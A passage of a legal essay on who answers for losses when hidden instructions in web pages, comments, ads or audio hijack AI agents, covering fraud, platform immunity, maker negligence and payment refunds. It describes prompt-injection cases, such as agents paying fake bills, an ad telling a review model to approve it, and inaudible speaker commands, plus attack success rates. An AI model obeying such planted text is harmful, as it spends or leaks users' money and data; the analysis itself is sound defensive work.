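Courts became involved when the hidden words were someone else's trademark. Site owners usually hid them in a metatag, a line in a page's code that describes the page to search engines. In *Brookfield Communications v. West Coast Entertainment* (1999), the Ninth Circuit stopped a video rental chain from putting a competitor's trademark, "MovieBuff", in its metatags. People who searched for MovieBuff might have found the chain's website and stayed there. They would have known whose website it was before they bought anything, but the court considered the initial diversion wrongful. It compared the metatag to a misleading billboard that sends drivers to the wrong highway exit.

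*Venture Tape v. McGills Glass Warehouse* (2008) is even closer to the new cases. A seller of stained-glass tape put a competitor's trademarks in his website's metatags and in white text on a white background. He admitted wanting to attract the competitor's customers. A federal appeals court upheld an award of about $230,000 in profits without requiring proof that any particular customer had been confused.

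In both cases, the judges considered the machine's effect on people, and a court would have to do the same with AI agents. But they were applying trademark law, so the precedents help only when the hidden text uses someone's brand. A shop would be at risk under them if it told agents to recommend it whenever a user asks for a named rival, but not if it only told agents to recommend it.

Later courts also grew more skeptical of this theory. In *Network Automation v. Advanced Systems Concepts* (2011), a case about advertisements triggered by a competitor's trademark, the Ninth Circuit looked closely at how the search results labeled the advertisements and thought that experienced internet users could tell them from ordinary results. An AI agent that names one product gives its user no comparable label, so this reasoning helps the shop less.

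The metatag problem also shrank because Google announced in 2009 that it did not use the keywords metatag to rank pages, which left little reason to put a competitor's name there. Agent makers can't solve the problem of hidden instructions as easily, because an agent can't ignore the whole text of a page it has to read.

### European and Chinese law

The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans conduct that is likely to deceive average consumers and lead them to buy something they would not otherwise have bought. As in America, a business can break the rules even when its facts are correct, if the overall presentation is deceptive. It can also break them by failing to make its commercial purpose clear.

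The directive also has a broader rule against conduct that falls short of professional standards and distorts consumers' decisions. It protects the average consumer whom the practice "reaches or to whom it is addressed". The shop addresses its hidden text to a machine, but the effect reaches the shopper through the recommendation. A separate ban on undisclosed paid placement in search results is less useful here, because the shop has paid nobody.

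The best European authority is a metatag case, *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology v. Peelaers* (2013). A maker of sorting machines had used a competitor's product names in its metatags. Internet users couldn't see the metatags, and a search engine processed them first. The EU's Court of Justice still held that this use was advertising, because it could indirectly influence people's choices.

This largely answers the shop's argument that it spoke only to a machine. The court was interpreting a different directive, on misleading and comparative advertising, which also protects businesses, so a rival shop could rely on it too. But the court decided only that the metatags were advertising, so a claimant would still have to show that the shop's text was misleading.

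British regulators can impose stronger penalties than the FTC can. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices without going to court first. That could deter a large retailer from using hidden instructions, though perhaps not a small marketing company.

China's amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids a business to use another's brand as a search keyword in a way that makes people confuse the two. It also restricts the use of data, algorithms and other technical means to disrupt other companies' online services, including by influencing users' choices. An agent maker might use this second rule against a company that planted recommendations, without having to prove that a shopper believed anything false. It would have to show that the planted text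 interfered with the normal operation of its service, which should be easier if the text hijacked the agent than if the agent gave an advertisement too much weight.

### Fraud when nobody believes the lie

A victim who sues for common-law fraud has to prove much more. The defendant must have knowingly made a false statement of fact and intended the victim to rely on it. The victim must then have justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result. The shop's instruction doesn't meet the first requirement, because an order to recommend a product is neither true nor false.

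The fake software license that Zscaler found fits better, because the page falsely claimed that buying the license would fix an error. If an agent repeats that claim and its user approves the payment, the user has relied on a lie passed on by the agent. American courts already allow lawsuits over lies passed on this way. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a liar can be liable to someone who hears the lie from a third party if the liar had reason to expect it to be repeated.

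If the agent pays without asking its user, no human believes the lie. A court could still treat the agent's reliance on the lie as the user's, much as it treats a company as having relied on a lie told to its purchasing clerk. The obstacle is that software isn't legally an agent in the way a clerk is.

Contract law offers a way around this. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to make a binding contract for its user even if no person reviewed the terms. It would be odd to hold users to a purchase because the software acted for them and then reject their fraud claims because only the software was deceived.

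The thief might also argue that the reliance wasn't justifiable because a sensible person would have noticed the license was fake. Ordinary carelessness doesn't usually defeat a fraud claim, but relying on an obvious lie can. Courts would have to decide whether the lie must be obvious to a person or to a typical agent. Most of the models in Zscaler's test didn't pay for the license, so the typical-agent standard might be harder for the victim to meet.

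Some criminal laws avoid the problem. The British Fraud Act covers a false representation submitted to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", with or without human involvement. Parliament added this because lawyers had doubted that anyone could deceive a machine. For the same reason, Germany created a separate offense of computer fraud in 1986, which includes causing a financial loss by using incorrect data to influence a computer's processing.

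The British wording covers a stranger whose comment presents a fake bill to an agent. It probably covers the podcast order too, because a voice ordering a product implies that someone in the household wants it. It would not cover a site owner who asks scrapers to leave, since the request is honest and the owner isn't trying to cheat anyone out of money. The shop is again the difficult case, because prosecutors would have to find a false statement in its instruction and prove that the shop was dishonest, so a consumer regulator is more likely to succeed against it.

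## When a broadcaster or platform answers for content made by others

If someone loses money to a fake bill posted in a comment section and nobody can find the poster, the victim may try to recover the money from the business that displayed the comment. American law holds a radio station liable for an alert tone in somebody else's advertisement, but it generally makes a website immune from liability for somebody else's comment, even if the website ignored a complaint. European law falls in between, protecting the website until it learns that the comment is illegal.

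### Liability along the whole chain

In 2014, the FCC cited SM Radio for a comedy-tour commercial. According to Radio World, an independent contractor made the commercial and opened it with about a second and a half of alert tones. An SM Radio employee previewed it and put it into a show, thinking the tones were too old and too short to matter. Sirius XM aired it six times. A listener complained, and Sirius XM gave the FCC a recording.

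SM Radio was liable for supplying the tone. Under the FCC's reading of the ban, Sirius XM also violated it by airing the tone, even though another company had inserted it.

The FCC doesn't pursue everyone the rule covers. In the 2025 settlement over the BBC's tornado program, it took money only from American Public Media's group and dismissed any pending complaints against the outside stations that had paid to carry the program. In the Fox case, the FCC held Fox responsible both as the network that sent out the promotion and as the owner of stations that aired it. Representatives of Fox's affiliates had contacted the company about the segment.

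A broadcaster sometimes pays to settle a case over content that someone else made. TEGNA's station, for example, settled over a promotion that the Jacksonville Jaguars football team had apparently produced, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *EAS tones in ad*.

This discretion makes a harsh rule tolerable, because the FCC can pursue the company whose single decision put a tone on hundreds of stations. If every household with an affected smart speaker could sue every carrier under a similar rule, lawyers would pursue the company with the most money.

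The FCC was also more cautious about stations that intruders hijack. Its June 2026 security rule, published in July (Federal Register, 2026), omits a proposed requirement for "sufficient security controls", a phrase that a regulator could easily use against any station after a successful attack. A station can check for itself whether it has taken the remaining precautions, such as using passwords of at least 15 characters or an equally secure alternative.

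### The American shield for websites

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protection covers practically every website and podcast host, including a small business with a comment section, but not radio transmissions. A radio station that airs a podcast episode can therefore be liable for a command hidden in it, while a website that hosts the same episode is immune.

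Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. The court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. A service that removed nothing would have been safer, and Congress wanted to end that incentive not to moderate. Section 230 therefore also largely protects hosts that remove objectionable material in good faith, even if they sometimes remove too much.

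The leading case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), began when somebody posted ads on AOL for shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He received a flood of abusive calls, including death threats. He complained to AOL repeatedly and sued it for reacting too slowly. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even after he had complained. The judges reasoned that if complaints created liability, a service with millions of users would remove whatever anyone complained about.

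Under *Zeran*, the business in the comment case probably owes the victim nothing, even if someone had reported the payment instruction a week earlier. That result is hard to justify, because deleting one obviously fraudulent comment takes a minute, whereas the judges in *Zeran* were worried about a flood of disputed complaints.

### The European shield

The European Union's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and acts promptly once it does. A host can also lose this protection against a damages claim if the victim shows that it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store.

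Hosts must let people report illegal content. A report gives a host knowledge of that content only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A comment instructing agents to pay a fake bill should easily meet that test. Hidden text asking agents to recommend a shop probably would not, because deciding whether it deceives shoppers would require legal analysis. The shop's web host could therefore leave the text up without much risk.

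This is a better rule for the comment case than *Zeran*, but it depends on somebody noticing the comment. An instruction in invisible text may stay online for months because no human visitor sees it to report it. An agent might also make the payment minutes after the comment appears. Notice would not help the first victim, but it would help later ones, especially if security researchers searched for such comments and reported them.

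### Which reasons still hold

Lawmakers treat stations and websites so differently for several reasons. A station needs a license and accepts conditions to keep it. It chooses its programs, it has only 24 hours a day to fill, and its staff can recognize an alert tone by ear. A large website publishes far more than its employees could read. They also often can't tell whether a post is illegal, since a libel looks like a true accusation.

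Carriers of content that triggers agents don't divide so neatly.

| Carrier | Does it need a license? | Does it choose the content? | Could people check all of it? | Could it recognize an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast network | No | Yes | Often | Only if it is audible |
| Advertising exchange | No | It sets rules but seldom picks each ad | No | Sometimes, with software |
| Marketplace listing | No | Seldom | Only on a small marketplace | Hidden text often, disguised sales talk seldom |
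| Comment section | No | Seldom | Only on a small site | Often, if the text contains a clear command |
| Live broadcast | Usually | It chooses the guests but not their words | Only with a delay | An audible command, if someone is listening for it |

A podcast network that commissions shows and sells their advertising is much more like a radio station than a message board. It can reasonably promise that no host will tell listeners' smart speakers to buy something. The platform in the podcast case distributes an episode it didn't choose, and it is no more likely than a listener to hear the inaudible command. It would be fair to hold the network liable for an audible command, but unfair to hold either company liable for an inaudible one.

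An advertising exchange uses software to auction space on a page, often while the page is loading, so nobody at the exchange can read each advertisement first. But the exchange earns money from the sale and usually has a contract with the buyer or its representative. It can therefore demand to know who the advertiser is, while the operator of a comment section often can't identify commenters that way. An exchange that accepts anonymous advertisers has a weaker claim to protection than one that can tell the victim whom to sue.

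A marketplace also takes a share of the sale, and American courts have sometimes held it responsible for its part in the transaction. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court let a woman sue Amazon over an exploding laptop battery from another seller. Section 230 didn't protect Amazon because her claim concerned its role in supplying the battery, not the text of the listing. A shopper misled by hidden text in a listing would have a harder time suing the marketplace, because that claim would be about the text.

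A live radio station has little control over what a guest says, even though its license seems to justify strict rules. If a caller suddenly orders a doll's house through listeners' smart speakers, the producer has a few seconds at most to react. Stations that relay the program, like the more than 70 that carried Bobby Bones's show, have even less control. A broadcast delay would give the original station a chance to cut the command. Without a delay, strict liability would mainly punish the station for taking calls.

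### What screening could catch

Carriers can find audible wake phrases fairly easily. Speech recognition software can turn a recorded program into text, and other software can search it for "Alexa" followed by something like a command. This search would also flag product reviews and Jim Patton's remark. Instead of removing a flagged program, the carrier can obscure one word or send the recording to the device maker for fingerprinting. A false alarm then means losing a moment of sound, though a journalist might still object to the cut.

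A carrier can often do more against inaudible commands by altering the audio file than by searching for them. Filtering out frequencies above human hearing would stop ultrasonic commands without changing what listeners hear, although few podcasts could deliver such commands anyway. Commands hidden in songs would survive that filter. Lowering the sampling rate worked well against one such attack, but it can also dull the music, and attackers who expected it could design their songs to withstand it. With existing technology, carriers could not meet a legal duty to catch every hidden command.

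Visible text is the hardest to screen fairly. Khodayari and colleagues found an instruction on about one archived page in 124,000. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flagged one innocent page in a thousand would flag about 124 innocent pages for every page with an instruction. Many of the correctly flagged pages would contain requests from site owners for scrapers to leave. The false alarms would include security tutorials, which quote the same commands. A host that deleted every flagged page would therefore remove much of the advice on resisting these attacks.

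Software can find invisible text by comparing a page's code with what a browser displays. Google already treats white text on a white background, text behind an image and text with a font size of zero as spam if they serve only to manipulate its search engine. It exempts menus that open when clicked, pop-up explanations and text for screen readers. A host that deleted all invisible text would make many pages harder for blind visitors to use.

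The comment section has an easier solution. If it accepts only plain text, commenters can't use white lettering or tiny type. They could still use invisible characters, but some of those have a purpose. Persian spelling uses one to keep letters from joining, and some emoji need another to display correctly. Google's *Updates to Abusing the Ad Network policy (May 2021)* (2021) takes a sensible approach, announcing a ban on invisible characters that "add no value to the ad content for users".

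A law could therefore reasonably expect a business to keep hidden formatting out of its comments, because the precaution is cheap and deletes nobody's opinion. This precaution would not stop a payment instruction in ordinary black text, but people could see that comment and report it. Requiring the business to judge the purpose of every sentence would cost much more, and most small businesses would probably close their comment sections in response.

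### What platforms already forbid

Platforms have started writing rules against instructions aimed at AI, though most cover only part of the problem. On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies apply to AI answers in its search engine as well as to ordinary results, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). A site that tries to manipulate those answers may drop in the rankings or disappear from them. That threat should matter much more to the shop with hidden text than to a thief, and it doesn't protect an agent that opens the page without going through Google.

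Anthropic has a more direct rule for its directory of connectors, add-ons that let its Claude models use outside services. Each connector describes its tools in text that Claude reads. In its *Review criteria*, Anthropic tells developers to describe what a tool does, not how Claude should behave. It rejects descriptions that contain hidden or encoded instructions, interfere with other tools or promote products. The Anthropic directory policy also excludes software that serves advertisements and requires all guidance on behavior to be readable by people.

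This works partly because a tool description has a narrow purpose, so a sales pitch or an order to ignore other tools clearly doesn't belong there. An ordinary marketplace can't apply the rule so strictly, since listings are meant to promote products, but it could still forbid sellers to address a shopper's agent. Anthropic scans every submitted connector automatically and lists it by default, but its reviewers test only some connectors by hand.

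Advertising companies mostly rely on general bans:

| Company | What it forbids | How well it fits instructions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Manipulating text, images or video to avoid detection | Covers many disguised instructions, but probably not a plainly visible one |
| OpenAI | Deceptive ads, scams and hiding forbidden content from reviewers | Covers fraud, but has no separate category for instructions to AI |
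| MGID, an advertising network | Triggering any action without "clear and informed user interaction" | Could cover an ad that makes an agent act, whether or not the text is hidden |

Google's *Evasive ad content* promises advertisers a warning at least seven days before their account is suspended and lets them appeal. That is fair to an advertiser who made a mistake, but a fraudulent advertisement could keep running for that week unless Google also blocks it. MGID's *Prohibited practices for advertising* has the most useful wording, although MGID probably had downloads and redirects in mind. Burger King's commercial would break such a rule on a network that applied it to sound.

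OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, describes how the company checks advertisements in ChatGPT. It uses software, including language models, to review an advertisement's wording, images and linked page, and people review the riskier cases. OpenAI refuses any advertisement that its systems can't evaluate. But an advertiser could hide a sentence in the advertisement telling the language model to approve it. OpenAI's ban on circumventing its enforcement would cover this tactic if someone detected it.

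Advertising exchanges will soon have more reason to care about prompt injection. In January 2026, IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, published plans for AI agents that buy and sell advertising space, including sample agents that companies can build on (NewscastStudio, *IAB Tech Lab releases roadmap to scale agentic advertising*, 2026). PPC Land's *IAB Europe explains agentic ad scaling* lists prompt injection among the basic weaknesses of such agents. An instruction in a sales offer could cheat an advertiser's buying agent, so blocking such instructions would protect the industry's customers' money as well as the public's.

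### Where the shield ends

Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from prosecution under federal criminal law, so a platform that knowingly helped a thief plant payment instructions could face wire fraud charges. An honest but careless platform has little to fear from such charges, since wire fraud requires intent. The exception also does little for the victim, because courts have generally held that it covers prosecutions and not private lawsuits based on criminal statutes.

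The immunity is also limited to information that someone else provided. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website for finding roommates required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter listings. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content and could not claim immunity for it. The site remained immune for what users wrote in an open comment box, because it had only invited them to write something.

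Section 230 probably doesn't protect a podcast network from liability for an advertiser's command that its own presenter reads out. It probably also doesn't protect a marketplace that gives sellers a field for instructions to shoppers' agents and encourages them to use it to demand a recommendation. A marketplace that offers an ordinary description field keeps its protection, even if a seller misuses the field. The hard cases involve software that selects or rewrites content. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect, but other courts have disagreed.

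Advertisers can't use the shield for their own advertisements. Burger King would be the author of its commercial whether it ran on television, in a podcast or on a website. An advertising agency that writes an instruction is an author too, and the FTC has long held that agencies can be liable for deceptive advertisements they helped create if they knew or should have known about the deception. This helps when a small advertiser has closed, because its agency may still be in business.

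Contracts also place responsibility on advertisers. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026), in force since October, makes the customer solely responsible for its campaign, including any text OpenAI's AI tools generated for it. An agency must use reasonable methods to vet its clients and is responsible for their actions. If a third party sues OpenAI over an advertisement, the customer must cover the cost.

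These terms don't bind the household that loses money. If OpenAI's software wrote the sentence that hijacked its agent, a court could decide that OpenAI had helped create the content and had no immunity. The household could then sue OpenAI for damages, and OpenAI would have to recover the money from the advertiser.

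## What the makers and users of AI agents owe

Suppose a command hidden in a podcast makes a voice assistant spend a household's money. Even if the household can't find whoever hid the command and can't sue the platform that carried it, it knows who made the assistant. The maker can usually do more than anyone else to prevent such a loss. But a victim who has lost only money has a weak claim against the maker under American law and the European Union's new product liability rules. The law on unauthorized payments may help more, although it predates AI agents.

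### The case for making the receiving side pay

The maker of an agent chose to let it act on text from strangers, and the user chose to connect it to a bank account. If only the person who wrote a hostile instruction is liable, the victim often bears the loss, because that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The maker can have the agent ask the user to approve each payment, which stops many thefts even when the model has followed a hostile instruction. Law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, and here that is usually the maker.

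Faith Kasparian, an intellectual property lawyer, made a similar point about Burger King's 2017 commercial, telling The Salt Lake Tribune that it was "unreasonable for Google not to have appropriate mechanisms in place" to keep third parties from activating its speaker. She thought the FTC might have a claim against Google for telling buyers too little. Google's printed guide asked owners to warn guests that the speaker might store what they said, but that warning protects guests' privacy and doesn't stop a commercial from activating the speaker. Acoustic fingerprinting later showed that better, though imperfect, mechanisms were possible.

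Kasparian suggested that Google could take legal action against Burger King. The maker's duty matters more when the author has done nothing wrong. If Jim Patton's remark had caused someone's device to order a doll's house, it would have been unfair to charge Patton for it, and the device's maker would have been the obvious party to refund the buyer.

Makers reply that they can reduce the flaw but not remove it. OpenAI, quoted by Khanna, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". A maker that had to pay for every successful attack might drop useful features or raise prices for all its customers to cover the losses. An agent's weak security also doesn't excuse the attacker who exploits it.

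Both replies are correct but limited. The first is a reason not to demand a perfect model, but a maker can still take precautions around an imperfect one. The second is a reason to hold the attacker liable, and it leaves open whether the maker is liable too.

### What the FTC wanted from Guess

The usual American precedent for blaming the company under attack is the FTC's case against the clothing company Guess. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc* (2003), the company's website had been open to SQL injection since at least October 2000. In February 2002 a visitor used that attack to read customers' credit card numbers. Netcraft identifies the person who found the hole as Jeremiah Jacks, a programmer who found a similar one at the pet-supply chain Petco. The FTC alleged that Guess itself had "created these vulnerabilities" by failing to take reasonable precautions.

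Guess settled without admitting guilt, according to ClickZ's *Guess Settles FTC Complaint*. Under the 20-year order described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2003), Guess had to run a written security program, test its safeguards and have an outside expert certify the program regularly. The terms included no compensation for customers.

Khanna argues that developers who fail to guard against prompt injection may likewise breach a duty of care. The Guess case only partly supports this, because the FTC mainly alleged that Guess's promise to keep customers' card numbers in an unreadable, encrypted form at all times was false. A maker that promised nothing would face less risk, but it would not be safe, because a federal appeals court held in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) that the FTC can also treat poor data security as an unfair practice.

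Guess could also have fixed its problem cheaply. Experts had been warning about such attacks since 1997, and one security organization had offered free protective measures since 1998. The FTC made the same point against Petco and against the clothing company Life is good, which had neglected simple defenses that were free or nearly free, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2008). Makers of AI agents have no equivalent fix for prompt injection.

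The case therefore supports a narrower duty than Khanna's. A maker may be careless if it left out an inexpensive safeguard such as a spending limit, but not merely because its model acted on a planted sentence. A maker that advertises its agent as immune to prompt injection is also making the kind of promise that got Guess into trouble.

### How often planted instructions still work

Makers now publish figures on how well their models resist these attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, VentureBeat and The Decoder reported the following results from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026.

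| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
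| Claude Opus 5 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Direct attacks written by OpenAI's own attack model | About 0.05% |
| Three versions of GPT-5.6 (August) | Instructions hidden in pages, emails, files and similar material | 2.94% to 3.77% |

The two companies used different attacks, so these figures can't show whose model is safer. Results also depend heavily on the test conditions. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, but in another a persistent attacker succeeded more than half the time. A court should therefore ask for results from a test that resembles what the victim's agent was doing.

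A result of zero also needs careful interpretation, because a model that fails a little over 2% of the time could pass all 129 browsing scenarios by luck, even if they had been a random sample of real attacks. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in its own test environments, not the chance of a breach in ordinary use. Independent results range from 1.6% in Khodayari and colleagues' summarization trials to about 15% of the models in Zscaler's payment test.

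Models are quickly getting better at resisting prompt injection. On Gray Swan's test, the success rate of attacks fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5, and Anthropic lists prompt injection among the areas where Opus 5 improved most. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. This progress helps makers show that they are trying, but it also strengthens victims' arguments, because a maker that lets an older model handle payments when it has a safer one will have to explain why. Even a 2% failure rate requires precautions outside the model.

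### What care requires

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. American judges often decide whether a defendant was careless by weighing the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. This approach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947).

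Hand's test works well for payment confirmations. Suppose answering one takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $36 an hour, so each confirmation costs 10 cents. If confirmations reliably stop fraudulent payments, they are worth requiring for $5,000 payments when more than one in 50,000 is fraudulent, and for $5 payments when more than one in 50 is. A careful maker would therefore have the agent ask about large payments and let small ones to familiar shops go through. Asking about every payment could even be worse, since people who see too many requests stop reading them.

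In *Prompt Injection Hacking*, Kilpatrick Townsend lawyers Bush and Gray take a similar approach to company data. They advise businesses to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what a hijacked agent can do. An agent can leak secrets to an outsider only if it has access to sensitive data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the worst leaks, even though the model can still be tricked. Bush and Gray also recommend having people review decisions such as hiring, and asking suppliers pointed questions about their defenses.

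A business that runs an agent can reasonably follow that advice, and it may owe it to its customers to do so if the agent handles their data. Consumers have far fewer ways to be careful, since they can't inspect a model or see invisible text. Bush and Gray describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, in which a single email could make the assistant leak a company's files without the recipient doing anything. It would be unreasonable to call that recipient careless. But a user who switches off payment confirmations, or approves a payment to a stranger without reading the request, could reasonably be called careless.

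The household in the podcast case falls between these examples because it never set a control on voice purchases. If the maker turned purchasing on by default, the household's fault is small at most, since the maker knew the device would be used in the same room as a loudspeaker.

Even a plainly careless maker may owe nothing, however, because American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. They make exceptions for some relationships of trust, such as between a client and an accountant. Software with access to a user's bank account looks like a good candidate for another exception, but a victim would have to persuade a court to create one. Otherwise the user's rights depend largely on a contract that the maker wrote, and such contracts usually limit what the maker has to pay.

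### Product liability and stolen money

Product liability lets a victim sue over a defective product, in some cases without proving that anyone was careless. In many American states, a victim who blames the design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. The victim could easily describe one, such as requiring confirmation before large payments. But a court might not treat the agent's software as a product, and here too the victim usually can't recover a purely financial loss.

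The European Union has settled the first problem but not the second. Its revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof too difficult. To decide whether a product is defective, the court considers the safety people are entitled to expect, including protection against attacks.

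A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may remove that defense for some products. Being unable to fix a known defect isn't enough, so the defense doesn't suit a flaw that makers describe in public. Makers could still argue that a person who has heard their warnings isn't entitled to expect complete safety.

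But the directive compensates only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. A family would have a strong claim if a planted instruction made an agent delete their photographs, but probably no claim under the directive if it made the agent send their savings to a thief. They could still sue under national negligence or contract law, but the gap is strange, because someone who plants an instruction is much more likely to want money than to want photographs deleted.

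### When a thief comes in between

A maker can argue that the thief's crime, rather than the agent's weakness, caused the loss. Older courts often accepted this argument. Under the modern rule, in section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime doesn't excuse a defendant who was careless because they ignored the risk of that crime. A hotel that leaves its guests' room keys on an unattended desk can't escape a claim by blaming the burglar. The risk of planted instructions is the reason to limit an agent's power to pay, so a maker that set no limit can't claim that a planted instruction was an unexpected cause of the loss.

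The European directive goes further in the victim's favor by requiring the maker of a defective product to pay full compensation even if a third party's act contributed to the damage. The maker may owe less if the victim was also at fault.

The thief can make the same argument, but it is much weaker. An agent's gullibility and a user's inattention don't break the chain of causation, because the thief was counting on them. Other stations' lax settings didn't excuse iHeart, even though iHeart had only made a mistake.

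### Dividing a loss of $5,000

Khanna cites a hidden instruction that researchers found on the web, which gave full directions for making a $5,000 payment through PayPal. Suppose the stranger in the comment case posts something similar and receives $5,000 from the user's agent. Also suppose the bank refuses a refund, the business is immune under Section 230, and a court allows the user's negligence claim against the maker.

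American juries commonly divide such a loss by assigning each party a percentage of the fault. The percentages here are invented. In the first version of the case, the maker let the agent pay new recipients without confirmation, and the user gave it access to an account holding far more than the bills required. The jury assigns 70% of the fault to the stranger, 20% to the maker and 10% to the user. In the second version, the maker had included a confirmation step and the user had turned it off. The stranger's share stays at 70%, but the maker's falls to 5% and the user's rises to 25%.

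In the first version, if the police find the stranger with the money, the stranger owes $3,500, the maker owes $1,000 and the user bears the remaining $500. Many courts would instead make the stranger repay all $5,000, because a victim's carelessness doesn't reduce what a thief owes.

The stranger will more often have vanished, and American states have different rules about who then bears the missing share.

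| Rule for the missing $3,500 | First version: maker pays / user bears | Second version: maker pays / user bears |
|---|---|---|
| The maker pays only its own share | $1,000 / $4,000 | $250 / $4,750 |
| The maker also pays the stranger's share | $4,500 / $500 | $3,750 / $1,250 |
| Maker and user split the stranger's share in proportion to their own fault | $3,333 / $1,667 | $833 / $4,167 |

The choice of rule matters more here than the jury's exact percentages. In the first version, it changes the maker's bill from $1,000 to $4,500. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* favors making the maker pay the stranger's share when the maker's fault was failing to protect the victim from that particular crime. This seems right in the first version, but harsh in the second, where a maker with 5% of the fault would pay 75% of the loss. The proportional split avoids that result and gives both the maker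 and the user a reason to be careful. Limiting the maker to its own share is the least attractive rule, because thieves who plant instructions usually vanish and the user would nearly always be left with most of the loss.

A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, generally deny a negligence claim to anyone who was at all careless, so the user there would recover nothing from the maker in either version. Many others bar victims who bear more than half of the fault. That rule could bar the user's claim in the second version if a court left the stranger out of the comparison, because the user would then bear 25 of the remaining 30 points of fault.

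A lawsuit is also a poor way to recover $3,333. The maker holds most of the evidence, and the user would need the agent's records and probably an expert to interpret them. For losses of this size, a bank refund would help the user more than a stronger right to sue.

### Who bears an unauthorized payment

American consumers already have a right to refunds for many fraudulent transfers. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. Consumers who report later can lose more, but the bank can't increase their share of the loss by arguing that they were careless.

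Everything therefore depends on who initiated the $5,000 payment, and there are at least three plausible answers.

| Who initiated the payment? | Reasoning | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The agent is the user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Perplexity's browser agent | The user |
| The stranger | The stranger took control of the tool, much as a thief uses a stolen password | The bank |
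| The agent's maker | The user gave the maker's service access to the account | The user, until the user tells the bank to withdraw that access |

The second answer is the fairest, since the user chose neither the payment nor its recipient. Regulators already treat a transfer as unauthorized when a thief tricks a consumer into revealing a password and then uses it. But the stranger here never had a password or contacted the bank, so the bank would have a reasonable argument against paying. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, concludes that existing payment rules "do not map neatly onto autonomous conduct".

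Requiring the user to confirm payments prevents most thefts, but it can leave the user without a refund when it fails. If the agent shows the user a fake bill and the user approves it, the user has authorized the payment, and American law usually leaves the user with the loss. A bank or agent maker that wants people to keep confirmations switched on should promise not to hold a mistaken approval against them.

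The result also depends on how the agent pays. Credit card rules limit a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50, but they don't apply if the person using the card appeared to have permission. A user who hands a card to an agent may have created that appearance. Businesses don't get the consumer protections, and usually bear the loss if a payment passed a reasonable security check they had agreed to. A user who pays in cryptocurrency generally has no bank to ask for a refund, which may be one reason both campaigns that Zscaler found involved it.

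European law puts more pressure on the payment company. If the company didn't require strong authentication, which normally means two separate proofs of identity, a consumer bears none of an unauthorized loss unless the consumer acted fraudulently. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people who are tricked into making a bank transfer, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. This rule was designed around the deception of a person, so it may not cover a deceived agent. Its fixed split is still a useful model because it avoids trials over each party's share.

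### Senate bill S. 5051

A Senate bill on consumers' AI agents would impose a duty of care but wouldn't change who bears the loss of the stolen $5,000. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026. The record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. It doesn't appear to have left the committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

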